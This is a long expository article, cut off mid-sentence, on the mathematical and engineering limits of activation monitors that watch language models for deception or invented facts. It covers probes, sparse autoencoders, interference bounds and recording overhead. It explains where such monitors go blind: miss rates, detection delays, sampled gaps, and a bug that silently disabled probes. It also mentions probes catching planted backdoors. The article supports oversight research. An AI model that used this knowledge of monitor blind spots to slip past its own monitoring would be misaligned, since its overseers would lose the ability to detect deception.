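# Mathematical limits on reading a neural network's internal states in real time

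## What it means to read an internal state precisely

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. While the network runs, it produces further numbers, called activations, which are its intermediate results. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent. One practical aim is to build a monitor, a second program that reads a language model's activations while the model writes and raises an alarm when they indicate something unwanted, such as deception or an invented fact. How good such a monitor can be is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what counts as a precise reading.

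### From text to activations

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The model starts by looking up a list of d numbers for each token, where d is the model's width and runs into the thousands for large models. Each list then passes through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta), and each layer does two things. An attention module moves information between positions, so that the list for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words earlier. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both modules add their result to what was there before. Leaving out a rescaling operation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

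h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, a list of d numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text. Each step generates one token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 steps, and in an 80-layer model each step produces 80 new residual stream activations. Because the modules add to the stream rather than overwrite it, something that layer 5 wrote can still be there at layer 60, whether or not any later layer uses it.

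A neural network's activations are digital numbers in a computer's memory, so a program can copy them exactly without changing the originals, although the copies take up space and take time to move. Measuring a physical state usually disturbs it, as when a pressure gauge lets a little air out of a tyre, and no device can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Neuroscientists can record from only a small share of a brain's neurons, and those neurons are noisy. Chris Olah, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), adds that a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network on as many inputs as she likes and return later to the same neurons, unchanged. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise lists access to full, noise-free activity among the main differences between artificial networks and brains.

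There is no uncertainty principle for activations, so the limits come from decoding them and from testing the monitor. Someone has to work out what the numbers mean, often without knowing what there is to find, and the decoding has to keep up with the model. Any estimate of how often the monitor errs rests on a finite number of test cases. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that in brain science, too, recording technology "was never the only bottleneck", since artificial networks remain hard to explain even with perfect data.

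### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The simplest idea of how a network does so, the linear representation hypothesis, assigns each feature a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its value at this step and m is the number of features. Most of the values are zero at any one step, since a paragraph of French contract law has little to do with baseball. The number of nonzero ones, the active features, is k.

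A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than d features by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one feature's value affects the reading of another. Suppose the directions for "French" and "legal text" both have length 1 and an overlap (inner product) of 0.2. An English contract on which "legal text" has the value 3 will then produce a reading of 0.6 along the "French" direction, even though it contains no French.

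Neither the linear representation hypothesis nor the superposition hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and they stress that superposition in large language models is not an established fact. Superposition was meant to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the feature directions do not overlap. This uncertainty matters because theorems about reading features generally assume that an internal state is a weighted sum of feature directions, and they do not apply where a real network departs from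 that assumption.

A linear probe, one of the two main tools for reading internal states, is a fixed weighted sum of activations used to detect one named property. To build one for French, a researcher collects texts labeled as French or not French, records the activations for each, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Probes take little compute, but someone has to name the property first and supply the labels. A probe can also score well by detecting something that is merely correlated with the property. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

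For features that nobody has named there is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns without labels. Its first half turns an activation h into a long list of values z, nearly all of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the activation, as ĥ, from the few that remain. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

so the SAE pays for a poor rebuild and also for using many entries, and λ sets the exchange rate. Each entry is a latent, a candidate for a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate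 Bridge, and to pictures of it too, although the SAE had trained only on text. What the SAE fails to rebuild, up to about a third of the variance here, is the residual.

### Four meanings of precision

The most obvious meaning is that the error in a feature's value is small, which can be defined in two ways. Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, in which a layer of width 1 has to store two features. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂, and a decoder reads a positive h as feature 1 being on and a negative h as feature 2 being on.

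| f₁ | f₂ | Stored number h | Decoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The decoder is right in three rows and wrong in the last. A worst-case standard asks that |f̂ᵢ − fᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature on every permitted input, where f̂ᵢ is the reading and ε the tolerance. By that standard the decoder fails badly: its largest error is 1, the whole range of the feature. The average-case standard is the share of variance explained,

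R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of fᵢ)

which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. Here the mean squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). If each feature is on 1% of the time, that comes to about 0.99. Both verdicts are correct. The bad row turns up once in 10,000 inputs and R² averages it away, which is a comfort or a problem depending on whether that row is the one a monitor exists to catch.

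The choice of decoder matters as much as the choice of standard. In this example, a linear decoder cannot exceed R² = 1/2, however rare the features are, because the other feature always contributes half the variance in h. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent.

Precision can also mean recovering the right directions, so that the cosine between a recovered direction and the true wᵢ is close to 1. An SAE can explain most of the variance in the activations and still miss most of the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Like the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, the 71% is for the whole activation and is not the R² of any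 single feature. Nobody can run the same comparison directly on a trained language model, because its true features are unknown.

Often a monitor only has to output yes or no, and its precision is then described by two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of real events that don't. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless steps produce about 100 false alarms. In the two-feature example, an alarm for feature 1 has no false positives and misses the 1% of real events in which feature 2 is also on. That 1% depends on the two features being independent. If feature 2 were on whenever feature 1 was, the same alarm would miss every event. Error rates therefore depend on the population of cases used to measure them, which may differ from the cases the monitor is later used on.

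Finally there is timing. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an event and the alarm:

delay = (step of the alarm) − (step at which the event began)

If a model begins to invent a citation at token 200 and the alarm comes at token 212, the delay is 12 tokens and the reader has probably seen the citation. A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect the invention.

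### Readable, used, explained

A reading can be precise in all four ways and still support less than people conclude from it. Different evidence is needed to show that the property can be read from the state, that the network uses the property, and that the reading explains what the network computes.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested separately where a model encodes information and where it uses it. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated it. A probe for the partner's level did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. To test for use, they took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise, added the difference between their activations at a chosen layer, and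 let the model continue. An effect of 1 means that the difference reached the last layer in full. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. By layer 40, the probe's accuracy had dropped to near chance.

Some rise with depth is expected anyway, because a change made near the end has fewer layers in which to fade. The model's output is better evidence. Late changes altered about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 altered almost none. These results come from one model on a small artificial corpus that a version of the same model wrote, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models or text.

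The mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the output also occurs outside conversations, and it runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some parts of the final layer hold an easily readable count that has no influence on the answer, while parts of the middle layers flip the answer although probes find little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for truthful versus deceptive answers into SAE latents and concludes that many of the latents the probe relies on do not drive the model's answer, though a smaller group influences both the probe and the answer.

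Being able to read a state may be enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues make this point about models with a planted backdoor, where simple probes detect the hidden behaviour very well without anyone knowing how it works. Claims about what the model is doing need more evidence, which they illustrate with refusal. Adding or removing a single direction in the residual stream can change whether a model refuses a request, which is good evidence that the model uses that direction. But other layers and components may also represent refusal, so that direction may be only part of the representation.

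Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a scale of six levels. In simplified form, with their first two levels merged, it looks like this:

| Claim | What would support it | Level in Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value within a stated tolerance | 1–2 |
| Identified | The method recovers the feature's actual direction | 3 |
| Replaceable | Swapping the activation for its rebuilt version leaves the model's behaviour intact | 4 |
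| Used | Changing the feature changes behaviour, by the route claimed | 5 |
| Explained | The account correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it | 6 |

The scale orders claims by how much they commit one to, but a claim can hold without those above it in the table. In the counting models, for example, the middle layers are used but barely readable.

### Bounds, trends and shortfalls

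Papers on all this speak freely of "limits", and the word covers three quite different things.

A bound is a theorem. If m directions of length 1 share d dimensions and m is larger than d, at least one pair must overlap by √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))) or more, a result from 1974 known as the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this comes to 0.03. No future training method will get the largest overlap below that. But a bound holds only under its assumptions, and changing them can be legitimate. The ceiling of R² = 1/2 in the two-feature example is a proved limit on linear decoders, and a slightly different decoder reaches 0.99 from the same stored number. (The width a layer needs also depends heavily on the kind of decoder.)

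A trend is a curve fitted to results. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss of their SAEs fell roughly as a power law in the amount of compute used, over the range they tried. This trend is useful for planning the next run, but it doesn't prove what happens outside that range, and the loss is only a proxy for whether the latents mean anything.

A shortfall is the gap between what current tools do and what is possible or needed. The 7–9% recovery rate reported by Korznikov and colleagues is an example, because it describes three SAE designs on one kind of artificial data and a better design could soon exceed it.

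*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a lower bound on how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started making things up. Under an assumed model of how text changes from faithful to invented, no detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can have a delay below about 1.3 tokens. A learned detector took 11–13 tokens at the same false-alarm rate, counting only the onsets it caught, and a simple linear one took 31. Most of that gap seems to be due to weaknesses in the detectors that could be improved. Some of it may instead exist because the bound is too low, if real text doesn't move between the two states as the theorem assumes.

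## Recording the activations: what an exact copy contains and costs

Exact copies of a large model's activations quickly add up. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of width 8,192, and each number in an activation usually takes 16 bits, or two bytes. Counting only the residual stream after each layer, one token comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

A service that runs 1,000 conversations at 50 tokens a second each would therefore produce about 65 GB of activations every second, or about 236 TB an hour. By comparison, an hour of text from all 1,000 conversations fits in less than 400 MB, because picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits.

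Most of those terabytes are redundant, because the weights and tokens determine every activation through fixed arithmetic. An operator can store only the tokens and run the model again when the activations are needed. But the second run takes about as much computing as the first, and it comes too late for a monitor that has to raise an alarm while the model is still generating text. Such a monitor has to read at least some activations as they appear. One layer's activations take up 16 KB per token, or 0.8 GB per second for the same 1,000 conversations.

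### How many states a layer can distinguish

At 16 bits per number, one layer's activation takes 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits to record, while the token at that position takes 17. Comparing it with a single token is a little unfair because the activation depends on the whole text so far, but 131,072 bits is still enough to record about 7,700 tokens.

The last few of each number's 16 bits may be rounding noise, so it helps to have a bound that takes precision into account. Suppose that every coordinate lies between −R and R, and that a reader can tell two states apart only if they differ by at least δ in some coordinate. Cut each axis into intervals of length δ, which gives at most 1 + 2R/δ of them. Two states that share an interval on every axis look the same to the reader, so the number N of distinguishable states satisfies

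log₂ N ≤ d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

For d = 8,192, R = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is about 90,000 bits. If δ = R, a reader can distinguish at most three levels per coordinate, but the ceiling is still about 13,000 bits. These are limits on how many states could exist, and a trained network may use only a small fraction of those states. The number of features a decoder can separate at once has a different and much tighter limit, which depends on how the features' directions overlap.

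As δ shrinks towards zero, the bound grows without limit, even at width 1, because a single real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode every book ever written. Finite width alone doesn't limit how much information a layer can hold, so any claim that a layer is too narrow to hold something needs an assumption about precision or noise.

The same problem spoils the standard measure of information. The mutual information between an input X and an activation h is

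I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h)

where H(X), the entropy, is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | h) is what remains of it for someone who knows h. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this quantity is useless for an ordinary deterministic network. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. If there is a finite set of inputs and the network's units have a strictly increasing response, almost every choice of weights gives each input its own state, and I(X; h) is simply H(X). With 4,096 equally likely inputs it is 12 bits in every layer, before training and after. Earlier researchers had reported that mutual information fell during training, but they had sorted each unit's output into bins, and the changes they saw came from the binning. (Units with a flat stretch in their response behave slightly differently,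 according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), but the measure has other problems there.)

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information meaningful by adding random noise of standard deviation β to every unit. For a single unit, the mutual information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters of inputs that remain distinguishable through the noise. A little noise barely affected a network that classifies handwritten digits, which made 50 errors without noise, 51 at β = 0.1 and about 2,200 at β = 0.5. But β is a choice, like δ, and the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with width, which rules out a direct estimate at width 8,192 for an arbitrary distribution of activations.

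### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information does obey one rule that applies to any monitor. For any function t and any property Y,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Computing on data cannot add information about anything, a result known as the data-processing inequality. An activation is a function of the text and the weights, so it cannot contain more information about the writer of a prompt than the prompt does. Later layers also cannot contain more than earlier ones if all positions are taken together, though a single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. Even so, Okamoto and Sarti's probe for a speaker's expertise did best at layer 8, not at the first layer.

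Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, remove the puzzle by measuring information relative to a reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes X, or nothing at all (∅), and gives a probability for every possible value of Y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any rule f in V achieves

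I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The second line is the V-information, the number of bits that the best available rule saves by looking at X. It differs from Shannon's measure, as encryption shows. If the encryption key is public and computing power is unlimited, an encrypted message and its plain text determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the message. But a program that classifies ordinary English will get almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version.

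In a smaller example, an activation contains two independent random bits, x₁ and x₂, and the property is whether they differ. The activation determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe that outputs a probability can do no better than predicting 50% for every input, so its V-information is 0. If the next layer also stores the product x₁x₂, the property becomes a weighted sum, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and the same kind of probe can recover the full bit. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

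V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible rule. If V contains only linear rules with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information is proportional to R² times the variance of Y. The maximum R² of 1/2 in the earlier two-feature example therefore limits the information that linear readers can use.

V-information is also much easier to estimate. For linear rules, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that does not depend on the width. With inputs, targets and weights all scaled to length 1 or less, about 100,000 examples are enough to estimate V-information to within 0.1 natural-log units with 90% confidence. Because of this scaling, the guarantee does not cover a probe that needs large weights to pick out a faint signal.

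### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models are injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The theorem assumes smooth components (specifically, analytic functions), random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite vocabulary and prompt length, and a finite number of gradient-descent training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

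The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random initial weights have probability zero of making it zero. The probability remains zero after each training step, because a step cannot map a region that has volume into a set that has none.

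Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same activation in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also built a method that recovers the prompt from one layer's activations at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first activation, then does the same for each later token. It works even if the activations contain errors, as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes on average, while a model running at 50 tokens a second writes ten tokens in a fifth of a second. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible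 in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

None of this makes a state readable in the sense a monitor needs, because the monitor's operator usually has the prompt already and wants to know something about it, or about what the model is doing with it. The theorem also holds before training, so a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about French or deception, gives different prompts different states just as surely as a trained one. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that probe failures are not due to missing information. This follows from the theorem for information about the input, in Shannon's sense, but the theorem doesn't show how much a reader with limited computing power could extract, which is what matters for most monitoring.

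The theorem applies to exact real numbers, so finite precision weakens the guarantee too. There are more possible 8,000-token prompts than possible values of a 131,072-bit activation, so on a real machine some prompts must share a final activation. However, nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, and no one has observed a collision in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a store of activations is in effect a store of users' text and deserves the same legal protection.

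### The smallest possible error for a continuous quantity

Some properties come in degrees, such as the age of a person described in a text, and for these statistics offers a bound on the error itself. Write θ for the true value and p(h; θ) for the distribution of activations over all the texts that share it. The Fisher information is

I(θ) = the average of (∂ log p(h; θ) / ∂θ)²

and it is large when a small change in θ shifts the distribution noticeably. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any estimate of θ that is right on average has a variance of at least 1/I(θ). Suppose one coordinate rises by 2 for each unit of θ and also varies for unrelated reasons, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. Then I = (2/0.5)² = 16, and nobody can get the standard error below 0.25 from one reading of that coordinate. The spread here comes from everything else the texts are about. That supplies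 the noise model which the bare network lacks, although it also ties the bound to a particular population of texts.

Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked this quantity layer by layer in a network that estimates the horizontal position of a small figure in very dark camera images. Nobody can estimate the full distribution of hundreds of numbers directly, so they started from a simpler quantity, the linear Fisher information,

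J(θ) = (∂μ/∂θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (∂μ/∂θ)

which needs only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. J is never larger than I and sets the limit for linear estimators. The two can be far apart. When θ changes only the spread of the activations and leaves their mean alone, J is zero, however much a nonlinear reader could learn. Weimar and colleagues closed the gap by passing the activations through random nonlinear functions, more and more of them, until J stopped rising.

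The untrained network lost much of the information before the output. After training, about 80% reached the output, which implies a standard error about 12% above the lowest that the images allow. The network seems to have lost the other 20% because it had to cover a wide range of positions, since the loss disappeared when it was trained on only the three positions used for the measurement.

In a plain chain of layers, Fisher information cannot increase with depth. Weimar and colleagues assume such a chain and leave networks with skip connections, including transformers, for later work. Skip connections may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because the complete residual stream after one layer, at all positions, is a function of the complete stream before it. Data looks like the harder problem, because the method needs many samples at closely spaced, known values of θ. Estimating a covariance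 matrix for 8,192 numbers takes well over 8,192 samples at each value. A camera pointed at a sliding target can easily supply them, but texts that differ in one measured quantity and are otherwise a fair sample are much harder to find.

### Reading only some of the layers

Recording only one layer out of 80 avoids storing nearly all of the data. Anyone who has layer 40 at all positions, together with the weights, can compute layers 41 to 80 by running the rest of the model, but recovering layer 10 requires inverting 30 layers.

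Control engineers call a system observable if measurements of its output determine its internal state. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies this idea to small networks by approximating the network as linear near one input, δy ≈ C δh, where δh is a small change in the hidden units and δy is the resulting change in the output. The i-th diagonal entry of the matrix CᵀC, called the observability Gramian, is the squared effect of unit i on the output. In one of Moon's examples, two units feed a single output with weights 1.1 and −0.7. Raising the first unit by 0.7 and the second by 1.1 leaves the output unchanged, because 1.1 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 1.1 = 0, so even a perfectly precise measurement of the output would not reveal the change.

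The same algebra works between two layers. Let J now be the matrix of derivatives from layer 10 to layer 40, over all positions. To a first approximation, a change at layer 10 that J maps to zero cannot be seen at layer 40. A change that J shrinks a hundredfold can be seen, but working back from layer 40 magnifies any recording error a hundredfold, so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1. The analysis can therefore rule out a reading or give the precision it would need. It does not show what a visible change means, and its result may not hold for the next input. Moon's networks have at most six hidden units, and the score used there counts only direct effects on the output. Every unit before the last hidden layer scores zero even though the output depends on it, so a low score can result from where one chose to measure.

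### What recording costs on a working server

*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much a server slows down when probes read its internal state during operation. Its overhead tests ran Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, on one GPU. The probes sampled rows of the key–value cache, where the attention modules keep a pair of vectors for each earlier token, and did not read the residual stream. For each sampled row, they calculated on the GPU how much error a compressed copy would have, and kept only running totals. The measured overheads therefore include arithmetic that a simple recorder would not do, but exclude the transfer of raw activations to another device, which a simple recorder would need.

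| Conditions | What the probes read | Change in throughput | Change in 99th-percentile wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many requests, no CUDA graphs | 1 call in 16 | −19.6% | +140.8% |
| Many requests, no CUDA graphs | 1 call in 64 | −3.9% (within noise) | +10.5% (within noise) |
| CUDA graphs, original probe | all 28 layers | −52.8% | +138.6% |
| CUDA graphs, optimised probe | all 28 layers | −10.2% | not given |
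| CUDA graphs, optimised probe | 1 layer of 28 | −0.9% (within noise) | −0.1% (within noise) |

The overhead was 113% when requests ran one at a time and every call was sampled. Wei and colleagues don't say which quantity rose by that much, but they describe this setting as the worst case, with no other work to mask the probes' overhead.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the server replays without returning to the Python program, which saves time. This broke the sampling, because the decision whether to read a given call was made in Python and took effect only once, while the server was recording the graph. The probes were nominally set to read one call in 64, but they collected nothing during the entire workload and added no overhead. The run still passed the team's check that all 28 layers had been read, because of readings left over from start-up. Wei and colleagues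 then switched from sampling calls to reading a fixed choice of layers. They also added a counter on the GPU that goes up only when a probe runs, and a low overhead figure means little without a check of that kind.

Sampling calls is also a poor way to monitor short events. If one call in 64 is read, spread evenly, a probe reads any given layer about once every 64 steps and misses an event lasting ten steps about five times out of six. Reading one layer at every step adds less overhead in these tests and leaves no gaps in time, but it depends on choosing a good layer to read. These overhead figures exclude any substantial decoding, which takes additional computing time.

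### When identical runs differ

Storing the tokens and recomputing the activations later works only if the second run repeats the first exactly. The second run comes close, but computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the standard 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format can't represent 2049 and rounds it down, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. On a GPU, that order can change with how many requests the server is handling at once.

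Wei and colleagues found the effect while measuring a baseline for other experiments. They restarted a server with nothing changed, set the model to always pick the most probable token, and got different text for 2 of 8 prompts. With so few prompts, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. In a separate test on a DeepSeek-V4 model, they compared the attention memory between repeated runs and found median relative differences of 0.21% in one part and 0.10% in another. That comparison used a summary of the entries' sizes, so individual numbers may have differed by more.

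Replaying the stored tokens keeps the text the same, because the second run doesn't generate its own. The small numerical differences remain, so a reading right at an alarm threshold can fall on the other side of it in the replay. A live copy avoids this because it contains the numbers the model actually used.

These differences also suggest a realistic value for δ in the counting bound. If repeat runs differ by about 0.2% of R in each coordinate, the ceiling for one layer drops from 131,072 bits to about 82,000, or roughly 10 of every 16 bits. This is a loose estimate, because the 0.2% figure comes from one model's attention memory and is applied here to another model's residual stream. Even under the lower ceiling, a single activation could hold as much information as thousands of tokens, far more than any probe or sparse autoencoder extracts today.

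## Reading known features: how many can be told apart at once

Suppose a language model represents a million features and 20 of them are active at one step. There are about 2³³⁸ ways to choose 20 features out of a million, so identifying the active ones takes about 338 bits. A layer of width 4,096 with 16 bits per number can hold 65,536 bits, which is far more than enough. Whether a monitor can identify the active features depends on how the feature directions overlap and on the kind of decoder. For now, assume that the monitor already knows every feature's direction. This assumption favors the monitor, since learning the directions is itself a hard problem.

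### Signal, interference and noise

Put the m feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W with d rows. The activation is then

h = Wf + ξ

where f is the list of feature values and ξ is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. To read feature i linearly, a monitor multiplies h by a reading direction vᵢ. Shi and colleagues split the result into signal, interference and noise, in that order:

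vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The interference depends on how the reading direction overlaps with the other features' directions, so the best reading direction for a feature is often not the feature's own. In the earlier example, an English contract read 0.6 along the "French" direction, which has an overlap of 0.2 with "legal text". If the monitor uses

v = (w_French − 0.2 w_legal) / 0.96

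instead, the contract reads 0 and French text still reads at full strength. The price is that v is 2% longer than w_French, so it amplifies noise by 2%. For two directions with an overlap of 0.99, the same trick would amplify noise sevenfold.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show how far apart the two kinds of direction can be. Start with many nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one per feature, and use each as both feature direction and reading direction. Then add 3a to every feature direction and 3b to every reading direction, where a and b are two more unit vectors nearly perpendicular to each other and to the rest. Any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's reading direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature's own direction. The readings still work if the layer is wider by a constant factor.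 A high cosine between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will confuse them. (This needs long vectors. If all feature and reading directions have length 1, accurate readings force the two to nearly coincide.)

A monitor can cancel all the interference at once if m is at most d and no direction is a combination of the others, but not if m is larger than d.

### Three directions in a plane

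A small example has three unit directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. Suppose feature values are never negative. The monitor reads each feature along its own direction and replaces any negative reading with 0.

| Feature values | Raw readings | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
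| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The monitor reads a single active feature exactly, at any strength. It reads two equally active features at half their true value, but still identifies both. A slightly more complex decoder also corrects the values by subtracting the smallest raw reading from all three and multiplying the results by 2/3. This gives 1, 1, 0 in the second row, and it is exact whenever at most two features are active.

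No decoder can fix the third row, because the three directions add up to zero. All three features at equal strength therefore produce the same activation as none of them. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes the activation. The clever decoder relies on at least one feature being off. Any guarantee for a layer with more features than dimensions needs a similar restriction on the inputs, usually that at most k features are active.

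### How much overlap is unavoidable

Let G be the m × m table of overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ between unit directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them differ from zero because the directions lie in d dimensions. Squares of d numbers with a fixed sum are smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d · (m/d)² = m²/d. That is also the sum of all the squared entries of G. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives this bound and notes that only tight frames reach it, which are arrangements that cover all d dimensions evenly. Removing the m ones on the diagonal leaves

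Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

The three directions in the plane reach the bound exactly, because their six ordered pairs at 1/4 each add up to 1.5 and the bound is 3 · (3 − 2)/2 = 1.5.

Dividing by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives an average squared overlap of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that average, which proves the Welch bound. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) describes it as the first in a family of bounds that Welch derived; the others bound higher powers of the largest overlap. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0156. Random directions also have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.0156 (1/√4096), so arranging the features carefully would barely reduce this average.

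Choosing separate reading directions doesn't lower the floor. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the squared interference weights (vᵢ·wⱼ)² add up to at least m(m − d)/d for any reading directions with vᵢ·wᵢ = 1. Without that condition, shrinking every vᵢ tenfold would shrink the interference tenfold, but it would shrink the signal equally.

### The ceiling on linear R²

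A similar argument limits the average accuracy of linear readings. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, all have variance σ², and there is no noise. Apart from constants, the m readings together are Mf, where M = VᵀW and V holds the reading directions. M has rank at most d, so it sends at least m − d perpendicular directions in the space of feature values to zero. Along each of those the readings carry no information about f, and the squared error is the full σ². Hence

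total squared error ≥ σ²(m − d)

average R² ≤ 1 − (m − d)/m = d/m

This puts the ceiling on linear decoders at 1/2 for two features in one dimension, 2/3 for three features in a plane, and 0.004 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

Correlated features can beat this ceiling. If the directions suit the correlations, the smallest linear error is the sum of all but the d largest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. The error can be zero if d shared patterns account for all the variation. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" received overlapping directions, and because the two words tend to occur together, interference from one improved the reading of the other. The twelve months formed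 a circle. The effect was strongest in narrow layers and in training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

This kind of help is risky for a monitor. A reading that relies on which features usually occur together is right on average but wrong on unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July", the example given in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026). If the monitor exists to catch unusual combinations, a high average R² is little evidence that it will.

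### One linear map for every input

Averages leave open what happens on the worst input. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of linear readings to satisfy

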